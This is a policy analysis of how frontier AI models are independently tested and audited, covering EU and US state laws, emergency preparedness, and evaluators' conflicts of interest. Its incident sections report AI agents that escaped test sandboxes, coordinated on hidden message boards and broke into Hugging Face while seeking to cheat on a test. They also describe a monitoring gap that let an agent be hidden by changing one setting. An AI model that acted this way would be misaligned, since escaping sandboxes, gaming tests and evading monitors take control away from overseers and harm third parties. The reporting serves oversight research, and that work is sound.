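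Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators for each systemic risk. A company does not have to do this if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception means that a shortage of evaluators weakens the rule in practice. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

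### What American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027. Neither state requires an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

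*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the state's SB 315 covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. From January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later, each must hire an independent auditor every year. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version the governor signed, bars the auditor and developer from holding a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result.

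The auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviation and assess the company's internal controls. These duties don't require the auditor to test a model. Because the developer writes the framework, a company that meets weak commitments could get a clean report, while one that falls slightly short of ambitious commitments could get a bad one. The audit can still reveal that a company skipped its own tests or ignored their results.

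California's newer laws regulate the testers. SB 813 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). The agency must consider an applicant's expertise, conflicts of interest and independence. It must also set up suspension procedures that take account of false statements and cybersecurity lapses. The law states that no developer has to hire an IVO.

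From January 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, bars unregistered people from carrying out certain AI audits, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). It applies to audits of the controls and systems a company needs to comply with state law, so a group that only measures how well a model hacks would probably not have to register. OpenAI supported both laws, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, warned that California was creating its own regime before national and international standards were ready.

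Sources give two bill numbers for Connecticut's IVO pilot, SB 5 and HB 5222, but HB 5222 is the one to use. The legislature first put the pilot in section 33 of SB 5, then replaced that section with section 47 of HB 5222, as the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) records. HB 5222 became the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), which repealed the earlier version.

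The pilot runs from October 2027 to March 2031, with at most five IVOs. Each applicant proposes an acceptable level of risk and a way to measure it, and the state decides whether to approve the applicant. The pilot ties approval to later outcomes more directly than most licensing schemes for testers do, because the state can withdraw approval if a verified model causes the kind of harm the IVO said it would prevent and that harm reveals a serious flaw in the IVO's methods.

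### What companies get for volunteering

Fathom, a non-profit, sponsored SB 813, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which government sets safety standards, licensed bodies check AI systems against them, and companies opt in to earn a trusted signal and "legal clarity". California's final law offers much less clarity than an early draft did. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the draft would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the law as passed, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

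In Connecticut, a company can use its verification only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage, and only for the risks that the verification covered. The verification is no defence against the attorney general or a state agency. A company also cannot use it if the company acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a required fix.

These limits make volunteering less attractive, and few companies may do it. I still think the legislators chose well. Under a presumption of care, an injured person would have had to overcome a certificate based on tests that cannot show a model is safe, issued by testers whom nobody yet knows how to certify.

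### The federal proposals

Congress has passed no law of this kind. Under the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, federally licensed IVOs would audit frontier developers twice a year. The draft would also override some state AI laws. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require assessments every six months by IVOs that the Commerce Department licenses. Kalkar and colleagues list both as focused on catastrophic risk.

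More proposals have followed. In December 2026, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* reported that a revised FRONTIER Act contained no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which comes closest to what the critics of testing want. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. All three bills would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place.

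The table compares the laws and the earlier federal proposals.

| Law or proposal | Does it require a test or audit? | What can follow from a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, by the developer; the Commission can also test | Orders to reduce risk, restriction or recall; large fines for breaches |
| EU code of practice | Outside tests for companies that sign, with exceptions | The developer must reassess the risk; the Act's penalties still apply |
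| California SB 53 | No outside test or audit | Up to $1 million per violation if the developer broke its framework or misled the public |
| New York RAISE Act | No outside test or audit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly outside audit of compliance from 2028 | Publication; up to $1 million, then $3 million, for violations |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No; they designate and register testers | Evidence in a lawsuit over harm |
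| Connecticut pilot | No; it approves up to five testers | The IVO can require a fix, or suspend verification |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Audits twice a year by licensed IVOs | Not law |
| FRONTIER AI Act (July version) | Assessments twice a year by licensed IVOs | Not law |

Two other states are at an earlier stage. Virginia has ordered a study of whether IVOs would be useful, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence.

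None of the American laws in force makes a dangerous test result an offence in itself. A developer commits an offence by breaking a published promise, misleading the public or skipping a required document or audit. The penalties are also small relative to developers' revenue. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any developer that Illinois covers, while a developer with worldwide turnover of €20 billion could face an EU fine of €600 million, or 3%.

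### One finding, used three ways

Suppose a developer promises in its published framework that its safeguards will stop at least 95% of requests for help with cyberattacks. In 2028 an outside evaluator sends 100 such requests to the public version of the model, and 12 get through. The 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate is about 7% to 20%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why more than the promised 5% got through.

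**As advice,** the finding can be used immediately. The evaluator tells a national cyber agency, which warns hospitals and banks to expect more attacks. The agency doesn't need to know whether the developer broke a promise, and a false alarm would waste some effort. The agency could reasonably have acted on a smaller test if it knew how uncertain the result was.

**As audit evidence,** the same finding is used more narrowly, to check whether the developer did what its framework said. An auditor in Illinois would compare the evaluator's requests with the ones the developer used. Perhaps only 4 in 100 requests got through in the developer's own test because they were cruder. The auditor would also check the dates, since the developer may have changed its filters between the two tests. If the framework did not specify which requests counted, the auditor might find no clear breach but criticise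 the company's internal controls for leaving the promise vague. The report would go to the state and the public with the developer's redactions.

**As grounds for enforcement,** the finding needs support that the first two uses do not require. The Illinois attorney general would have to persuade a civil court, normally on the balance of probabilities, that the company broke its framework. The company's lawyers would argue that the evaluator tested a different version, chose unfair requests and used a method that the field has not accepted. The attorney general would want the full logs, a second team that got a similar result, and a witness who could explain both. The engrossed Illinois text lets a developer stop auditors from taking notes or keeping copies, so some of this evidence might be hard to get, and an auditor could reach a sound conclusion without having the records to prove it.

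The Commission could instead treat the 12 answers as a reason to run its own evaluation, with access that the first tester did not have. If that evaluation raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission could order better safeguards without proving that the developer had broken a promise.

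## What must be ready before an emergency?

An emergency may give testers only a weekend, while an enforcement case can take months. In a routine test, the evaluator picks the question, prepares the tasks before the model arrives and publishes when the work is finished. In an emergency, somebody else asks the question and needs an answer by a certain hour. The first facts come from victims' logs or from a company that hasn't finished its own internal investigation, and much of the evidence is secret. A test that finds nothing reassures officials even less than usual, because the testers have barely started. Several agencies also need the same answer at once. If a bank regulator and a cyber agency hear different accounts of a model, they will give the public different warnings.

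### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

IFP writes that the US government had more than a year of warning that models were close to running large cyberattacks on their own. In the days after Anthropic released Mythos Preview, the White House still had to hurriedly assemble an interagency task force. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives into an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access to the model.

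The US government had some capacity at CAISI, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model in April. But the US had not settled which agencies would get a dangerous new model, or how soon. IFP does not explain why CISA had to wait or what the task force concluded. IFP was also arguing for a larger CAISI budget, which gave it a reason to stress the disorder. But a larger budget would not by itself have given CISA access, because CISA was waiting for permission.

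### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cyber tests escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, while looking for a way to cheat on the test.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports warning signs nearly eight weeks before security staff opened an incident. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. In late May an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. Security staff opened the incident the next day, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume, but those leading the response did not know about the agents' message board or why it mattered. By 8 July the agents had built a new message board.

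The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring didn't raise an alert until 19 July. OpenAI then moved quickly, making the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July and announcing it on 21 July. It had a security team and could call on outside advisers such as the security company CrowdStrike, but it had no reliable way to get a strange observation from May to the people who needed it in July.

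Outside investigators took longer to arrive. OpenAI agreed terms with METR on 29 July, ten days after the alert. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and one person from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. On 26 August they reported that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

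Much of the investigation was improvised. The original plan was two days on site, and the team began with about 285 transcripts of agents' work. OpenAI invited the team back twice and eventually supplied about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI's cyber filters interfered with the analysis until the company switched them off. The company also raised the team's limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. If the transcripts averaged 5 million tokens, reading them all once would take about 2.7 hours at the original limit and 16 minutes at the final one.

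The team used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, about 40% of what CAISI could have spent on computing in all of 2026. It had to leave most of the transcript reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but could not rule it out. Another developer's model would have been a useful check, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model read its transcripts.

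OpenAI redacted details of how it trained and used the main model. The agreement also excluded the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's response and whether the agents had attacked anyone else. METR, whose ties to AI companies have drawn criticism, wrote that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting decisions. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted a law that, after a severe enough incident, would give investigators the access US transport crash investigators get. Such a law would remove the need to keep companies willing to invite investigators, but Congress would have to pass it.

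### The cryptography disclosure, December 2026

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers.

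More was ready in this case than in the other two. Both companies were testing for this ability before release and had officials to call, and replacement standards already existed. Problems began when the government tried to warn the public.

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) said the discoveries posed a "significant threat" to encryption (The Korea Herald, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'*, 2026). The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office jointly said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Both statements can be true, but a hospital that read them would not know how soon to act.

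Late on 3 December, NIST posted a short statement that named no algorithms. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) thinks the statement's reassurance was about a different discovery that Anthropic had published on 30 November. Also on 3 December, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) quoted experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. By the next day, well-known security specialists were passing on hints that AI had broken a widely used standard. The price of Bitcoin fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) calls the week a "chaotic rollout" and quotes an official telling people they did not need to hoard food.

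The companies have not said which algorithms are weak, how they found the weaknesses or exactly when. They have a good reason to hide the method, since attackers could use it. But without the dates, nobody outside can work out how long the government held the warning or judge whether the delay was justified. Soghoian also understands that the experts who know the details have promised secrecy, so the people best able to correct the rumours could not.

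### What to arrange in advance

Each case points to something that people could have settled months earlier.

| Arrangement | What to settle | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Access agreements | Which agencies get which versions of a model, and within how many hours | CISA waited weeks for Mythos Preview |
| Cleared staff | At least two people in each specialism who may see secret findings | Few people could assess the cryptographic weaknesses |
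| Reserved computing power | Guaranteed machines, high rate limits, and models from more than one developer | METR's team depended on OpenAI's credits and model |
| Counsel on call | Draft terms for an investigation, and a lawyer who answers at night | METR and OpenAI agreed terms ten days after the alert |
| Secure channels | A way to send logs that avoids systems an intruder may control | The agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform |
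| Contact lists | Names, deputies and night numbers, inside companies as well as agencies | OpenAI's May observation did not reach those leading the July response |
| Rules for disclosure | Who speaks, what stays secret, and when to review that | Agencies issued warnings that seemed to conflict |
| Exercises | Regular practice using the real accounts and phone numbers | An untested arrangement may fail on the night |

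An exercise should produce a measurement, such as how many hours a tester needs to get a working account on a new model, or how many hours three agencies need to agree on one paragraph. At IFP's staff rate, a two-day exercise for 20 people costs roughly $64,000 in staff time. At least one exercise a year should be unannounced, because people who know the date will prepare for it, for example by checking their passwords.

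### Two proposals for reporting incidents

The first proposal is an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). As IFP describes it, banks, utilities and other infrastructure providers would report AI-enabled attacks and weaknesses to the centre, which would alert the rest of the network so that others could fix the same problem. CAISI would help run it with the Department of Homeland Security and the White House cyber office. IFP thinks its $26 million version of CAISI could do very little of this, while the $84 million version could help set up the centre and analyse the reports.

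The second proposal came from OpenAI, after outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by its agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company admitted it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for disclosing misalignment.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* followed on 16 September. It sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose cases in which its models behave in unintended ways, and came with six reports from the previous six months. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI would bring in third-party auditors for complex cases. The scheme is voluntary, and Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, told Curi that relying on companies' goodwill is not enough.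 The wiki episode supports his view, since OpenAI admitted it the day after the outsiders published.

METR has asked for something similar across the industry. Under its proposal, described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, companies would log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. The log may be more useful than the investigations because it could capture near misses, which aviation investigators study as well as crashes. The messages that OpenAI's team noticed in May were a near miss.

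Neither the AI-ISAC nor OpenAI's framework would obviously have caught the cryptographic weaknesses, because no bank had suffered an attack to report and the models had not misbehaved. A complete system also needs a way for developers to report a dangerous ability they discover before anyone has used it. In December, this happened through private conversations between two companies and the government. Both companies had signed the White House Accord of 29 September, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments.

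### The first 72 hours

Suppose the AI-ISAC exists, and at 6 p.m. on a Friday two American hospitals tell it that an intruder is moving through their networks faster than any person could. Evidence in their logs points to a model released a week earlier. The centre's duty officer uses the **contact list** to call CISA, the developer and CAISSI (formerly CAISI). The officer sends the logs over a **secure channel**, because the intruder may be reading the hospitals' email. **Counsel on call** confirm that the hospitals may share the logs once they have removed patients' details.

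By 9 p.m. CISA has taken charge, because the agencies had already agreed that it leads on attacks against infrastructure. The developer saves the records of the suspect accounts and a copy of the exact model version, as its **access agreement** requires. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

Overnight, CAISSI's testers check whether the model can do what the logs record, and whether its safeguards would stop it. They run 20 attempts on each of five practice networks with safeguards on, then repeat them with safeguards off, for a total of 200. At $10 to $50 each, the attempts cost at most $10,000. But if each takes five hours, running them one after another would take about six weeks. To finish by Saturday morning, the testers need **reserved computing power** and a rate limit high enough to run them all at once.

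At noon on Saturday, CISA sends every hospital one bulletin. It describes what the intruder does and how to block it, how confident the testers are, and when the next bulletin will come. It leaves out how to reproduce the attack. Under the **rules for disclosure**, CISA can send the bulletin without waiting for every agency to approve the wording, and other agencies may not issue their own versions.

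On Saturday evening, a second team of **cleared staff** from outside CAISSI repeats the test and checks the transcripts for cheating. The team finds a simple trick that gets past the safeguards. The developer must then decide whether to restrict the model. CAISSI can advise the developer but not order it to act, so an access agreement can at most commit the developer to answer within a few hours.

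Work continues in shifts through Sunday. Keeping six people on duty around the clock in 12-hour shifts takes at least 12 people, more than half the staff that CAISSI's $10 million appropriation would support. By 6 p.m. on Monday, CISA and the developer have published a joint account, including what they are withholding and when they will reconsider. Outside investigators start work the next morning under terms that lawyers drafted months before. If the agencies have held exercises, they will already have found problems such as the developer's night number going to an office switchboard.

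### Paying for people who seem to be waiting

Readiness is hard to fund because it produces no visible results in a year without an emergency. A week spent updating contact lists does not count toward the model reports that NIST promised in its budget request, so a director with a small budget and a target to meet will put the work off.

Several options cost less than a permanent emergency team. A retainer is a yearly fee paid to an outside firm to send people when called. With a shared roster, universities, agencies and evaluators agree in advance to release trained staff for a few weeks. A reserve fund is money that someone can spend quickly.

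The table compares the options for a hypothetical centre that wants ten extra specialists for up to six weeks of emergencies a year. It uses IFP's rate for staff. The retainer costs 20% of a full team's pay, plus double rates when the firm sends people. The roster has 40 members, who each train five days a year, and the centre pays for their time.

| Option | Quiet year | Year with six weeks of emergencies | Main weakness |
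|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent team of ten | $3.5 million | $3.5 million | Looks idle |
| Retainer | $0.7 million | $1.5 million | Other clients may call at the same moment |
| Shared roster | $0.3 million | $0.7 million | Employers may refuse to release people |
| Reserve fund of $1 million | Nothing spent | Up to $1 million | Money alone does not supply trained people |

On these assumptions, the retainer stays cheaper than the permanent team until emergencies take up about 21 weeks a year. But a retained firm may also work for the developer under investigation, so the contract should name a replacement in case of a conflict of interest. The roster is the cheapest option, but also the most likely to leave the centre short of staff in a large emergency, when every member's own employer is busy too. A roster should therefore be several times larger than the team it has to supply.

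A reserve fund works well for computing, travel and overtime. It needs a rule that lets one named person release money within hours, and the money must not expire at the end of the budget year. IFP notes that the Commerce Department's Non-Recurring Expenses Fund, which typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year, could pay for surge capacity. But that fund is for one-off needs, and department leaders would have to choose CAISSI over other claims each time.

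Emergency staff can do routine work between incidents, which mostly answers the objection that standing capacity is wasteful. The objection is fair because serious incidents are rare, tools built for the last one may not suit the next, and the same money could pay for routine tests that prevent an emergency. But emergency and routine work both need people who can run a cyber range, draw out a model's abilities and read transcripts. Routine testing also keeps their tools and accounts up to date, which a team that only waited would struggle to do.

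The reply works better for a large centre than for a small one. If ten people leave routine work for six weeks, a centre of 184, the size that IFP's $84 million implies, diverts about 5% of its staff. A centre of 22, about what $10 million pays for, diverts nearly half, and any model released in those weeks may go untested. A centre that small would do better to keep two or three people on a duty rota, put its lawyers on retainer, and rely on a roster and a modest reserve for the rest.

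## Who pays for evaluation now, and can payers influence the findings?

Most publicly reported evaluations of AI models are paid for by the company that developed the model. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were the developers' own. Among the rest, the same few outside groups recur across developers, and in some cases a developer helps to fund the group that tests it.

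The outside groups also share a small set of funders, made up of foundations, companies and governments. The paper compared this concentration with what chance would produce. In such a test, researchers usually assign the funding links at random several thousand times and measure the concentration each time, for instance by summing the squares of the funders' shares. With ten equal funders, that sum is 0.10. If one funder provides half the links and nine split the rest equally, it is about 0.28. If the real figure is higher than nearly all the random ones, chance is a poor explanation.

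The concentration was significantly greater than chance would produce, but this is unsurprising. Some foundations are far richer than others, and one with an AI safety programme will naturally support several groups in such a small field. The result suggests that several evaluators could run short of money at once if one large funder withdrew. It doesn't show that anyone influenced a finding.

The map also misses outside tests that developers chose not to cite, because it starts from system cards, and a count of evaluations gives a quick question set the same weight as a month of red teaming. Undisclosed funding is a bigger problem. If a developer pays an evaluator under a confidential contract, a map built from public records shows only the foundations that the evaluator names, so the field looks more dependent on charity than it is. Free computing and early access to models are also valuable,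 but they rarely appear on a list of donors.

Even good disclosure has gaps. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies AI progress, lists every donation of $70,000 or more on its page *Our funding*. The stated amounts since 2022 total about $50 million, 96% of it from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. The page also names Epoch's larger company clients, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, but does not list what they paid.

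### Eight routes of influence

Funders can shape what the public learns by choosing which topics are tested, even if they don't influence the results. Open Philanthropy paid for several sets of test tasks through a call for proposals, and the British and American institutes later used some of them to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Because such tasks need funding, dangers that no funder worries about may go unmeasured. Companies also have their own views on what to test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes outside assessments partly as a way to confirm evaluations or claims, so the developer's claims are the starting point.

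An evaluator that needs next year's contract has a reason to be lenient with the client. Bias can arise even if every evaluator is honest, because some are stricter than others. If developers rehire only the lenient ones, the strict ones go out of business. Foundations can also decline to renew funding, so the terms of their grants affect an evaluator's independence too.

**Access.** A company may influence even testers it doesn't pay, because they need access to its models. Researchers may avoid findings that could jeopardize future access, even if nobody asks them to. A reader commenting on Buck's *Notes on axes of variation in third-party risk assessment* described the dilemma that a tester who keeps quiet can go on watching but becomes complicit.

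**Free computing credits.** *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the programmes behind 12 African evaluation projects. None offered long-term access that renewed automatically. OpenAI decides whether to renew researchers' credits, Anthropic makes researchers reapply, and Amazon's credits last 12 months. None of the commercial programmes discloses its rules on what recipients may publish. In one project, the African research community Masakhane used free credits from OpenAI to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and several of the project's co-authors worked for OpenAI. Masakhane designed the test and published independently, but could not have continued without access.

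Adan and colleagues conclude that projects that controlled a test's design, but not the resources it ran on, were never more than partly independent. This result follows largely from their definitions, because they rate independence as "partial" when a project depends on resources that somebody can withdraw. The description of the credit programmes is more useful than this conclusion.

**Publication approval.** A developer with the right to approve publication can mislead readers by blocking unfavorable reports, even if it never edits one. Suppose evaluators test 100 models and find a serious problem in 40, and developers approve all 60 clean reports but only 20 of the 40 reports of problems. Readers then see problems in 20 of 80 reports and think the rate is 25% rather than 40%. METR once worked under stricter terms. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR did its early work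 on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. METR asked people not to call that work an audit.

**Equity.** Someone who owns shares in a developer loses money if a bad finding lowers the share price. Shares in an evaluator can also create a conflict of interest. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, recalls that Dan Hendrycks helped draft a California AI safety bill, SB 1047, while involved with Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company that might have gained from it. Hendrycks resolved the conflict, but Leicht thinks the episode cost the bill some support. Epoch AI invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks within a diversified portfolio. One test result would hardly change the portfolio's value, but the stocks give Epoch a small stake in the industry's success.

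**Future jobs.** AI companies pay far more than non-profits and governments, so an evaluator's staff may be reviewing their next employer. Other industries use cooling-off periods to manage this conflict. Senior US bank examiners, for example, generally have to wait a year before joining a bank they supervised. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests a similar rule for AI evaluators, but warns that it could make recruitment harder in a field with few experts.

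**Shared beliefs and social ties.** People who trained together, share friends and worry about the same dangers may make the same mistakes even if no one is paying them. Leicht points out that the funders of many prominent evaluators also fund policy groups that lobby for evaluations. This could push findings towards alarm, since a frightening result attracts attention and supports the case for more testing. A developer may not mind, because a result that makes a model look dangerous also makes it look capable. Leicht proposes that strictly commercial evaluators do the testing, while governments and civil society decide which tests to order. That would reduce the influence of shared beliefs but make the evaluators depend on whoever orders the tests.

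A ban on company payments to evaluators stops developers from using the renewal of funding as leverage. It also covers free credits if it is written to include gifts in kind. Developers can still influence findings through access to their models, approval over publication and the prospect of future jobs, and evaluators may still own shares in these companies or have friends there. Foundations and governments that fund evaluations can still choose the topics.

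### What drug trials and credit ratings show

Medicine has much better data on how sponsors affect results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review for the research network Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the treatment worked (95% confidence interval 19% to 37%), so if half of the other studies found that a treatment worked, about 64% of sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

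The sponsored studies did as well as the others on standard checks of method, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. A reviewer who checked only the methods would have missed the difference. Some of the difference may be innocent, because companies may pay mainly for trials of drugs they expect to work. But a sponsor can also compare its drug with a weak rival, or publish selectively.

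In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner and colleagues checked whether 74 company-sponsored trials registered with the US drug regulator, the FDA, had appeared in medical journals. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA considered 51% of all 74 positive.

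This comparison holds well for choice of topic and publication approval. An AI developer often chooses its outside testers, and it decides which of their results go into its system card. The 27% figure doesn't apply to AI, because a drug company wants its product to pass, while an AI developer wants low scores for danger and high scores for ability. Turner and colleagues could compare journal articles with the FDA's full list of trials. Nobody has such a list for AI evaluations, so selective publication would be much harder to detect.

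Credit ratings give more convincing evidence than the drug studies that payment itself influences findings. The agency Moody's began charging companies to rate their bonds in 1970, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for corporate bond ratings until 1974. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's serves as a control because it charged companies throughout this period. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's at first, and the gap disappeared once S&P also charged the companies. S&P raised its ratings mainly for bonds that promised higher fees or carried more risk.

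Griffin and Tang, in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), examined 916 bundles of debt (CDOs) rated by a leading agency. Before April 2007, 91% of those rated AAA, the agency's top grade, met only its own standard for the next grade down. The study did not compare these ratings with ones that investors paid for, so it cannot show that issuers' fees caused the shortfall.

The credit ratings market resembles evaluation: it has a few firms, repeat clients and customers who can shop around. But many bond issuers needed a rating because rules used ratings to limit which bonds investors could hold. An AI developer gains much less from a good report today. Developers will gain more, and the comparison will fit better, if the law rewards verification, as Connecticut's pilot begins to do in lawsuits over harm. The comparison has little bearing on an evaluator that refuses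 company fees.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a test of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. The following month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the test's development and could see most of the problems and solutions. Some mathematicians who had written problems said they hadn't known.

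Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was holding some back as a check. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said the company had downloaded the problems long after it had finalized o3's training data, and had not trained on anything aimed at the test.

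The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This does not prove that OpenAI had cheated, because the public model was a different version and used less computing power. The secrecy about OpenAI's funding and its access to the problems was a clearer fault. Mathematicians could not make an informed choice about whether to help with a test that OpenAI was paying for, and readers could not take OpenAI's access into account when they saw the score.

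Epoch AI now commits to disclosing industry sponsorship and data access agreements, and says it considers whether it will have full editorial independence before it accepts a partner. OpenAI is still a client, and in 2026 it paid for an audit of FrontierMath's data. Epoch tries to charge at least what industry consultants would, and spends the profits mainly on its public research. A company contract can therefore support work the company never sees, but Epoch's other research would suffer if it lost the client.

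### METR's policy and its critics

METR says it takes no funding from frontier AI companies, but it accepts free computing from them, as it did for the Hugging Face investigation. It also depends on them for access. METR lists at least three reviews of Anthropic's work published in the first months of 2026, all of which required Anthropic's cooperation.

Critics have focused on the people at METR. Curi reported in September 2026 that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. He also founded the research group in which METR began. An Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR, and critics singled out people there for their ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose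 members consider advanced AI one of the greatest threats to humanity.

A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Companies and safety officials told Curi that AI research has always been a small community, and that people from the companies are well placed to judge what models can do. Both replies are reasonable. The Hugging Face report also embarrassed OpenAI, which is some evidence against favouritism, even if METR drafted parts of it with future invitations in mind.

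The critics allege two biases that would push findings in opposite directions. Friendly ties with companies might make an evaluator too gentle, and a belief in catastrophe might make it too alarmed. These biases need not cancel out, because an evaluator could overstate a distant danger and still be too polite about a company's careless security. METR could answer much of the criticism by stating in each report which staff had close ties to the company and what work they stayed out of.

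### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work in a developer's offices, with access to its staff and internal systems. METR tried this first, in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that, among other flaws, the monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, so changing one setting hid an agent from it. Anthropic fixed another bug less than 24 hours after METR found it. An outsider with only the finished model could not have found either problem.

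Anthropic promised in September to host such evaluators, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that they are key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. Kalkar and colleagues worry that the arrangement will normalize evaluation on the companies' terms and narrow its purpose to what developers need. Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for months may also come to see problems as the staff do.

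*Embedded Assessments* still recommends a continuous presence, because a developer's systems change too quickly for occasional visits. It also points out that a company free to choose when to invite an evaluator may do so when it expects favorable findings. Other industries already accept the risk that inspectors become too familiar with the people they inspect. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every plant and rotates them, which limits how close they get to plant staff. Embedded AI evaluators, unlike nuclear inspectors, can stay only as long as the developer allows, and there may be too few of them to rotate.

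According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic also formed a partnership with Accenture, a large consulting firm, to create a full-service evaluation practice. Accenture has far more staff than any non-profit evaluator and could survive losing any single AI company as a client. But the two firms had already set up a joint business group in December 2025 to help companies adopt Claude, so Accenture earns money when Claude sells.

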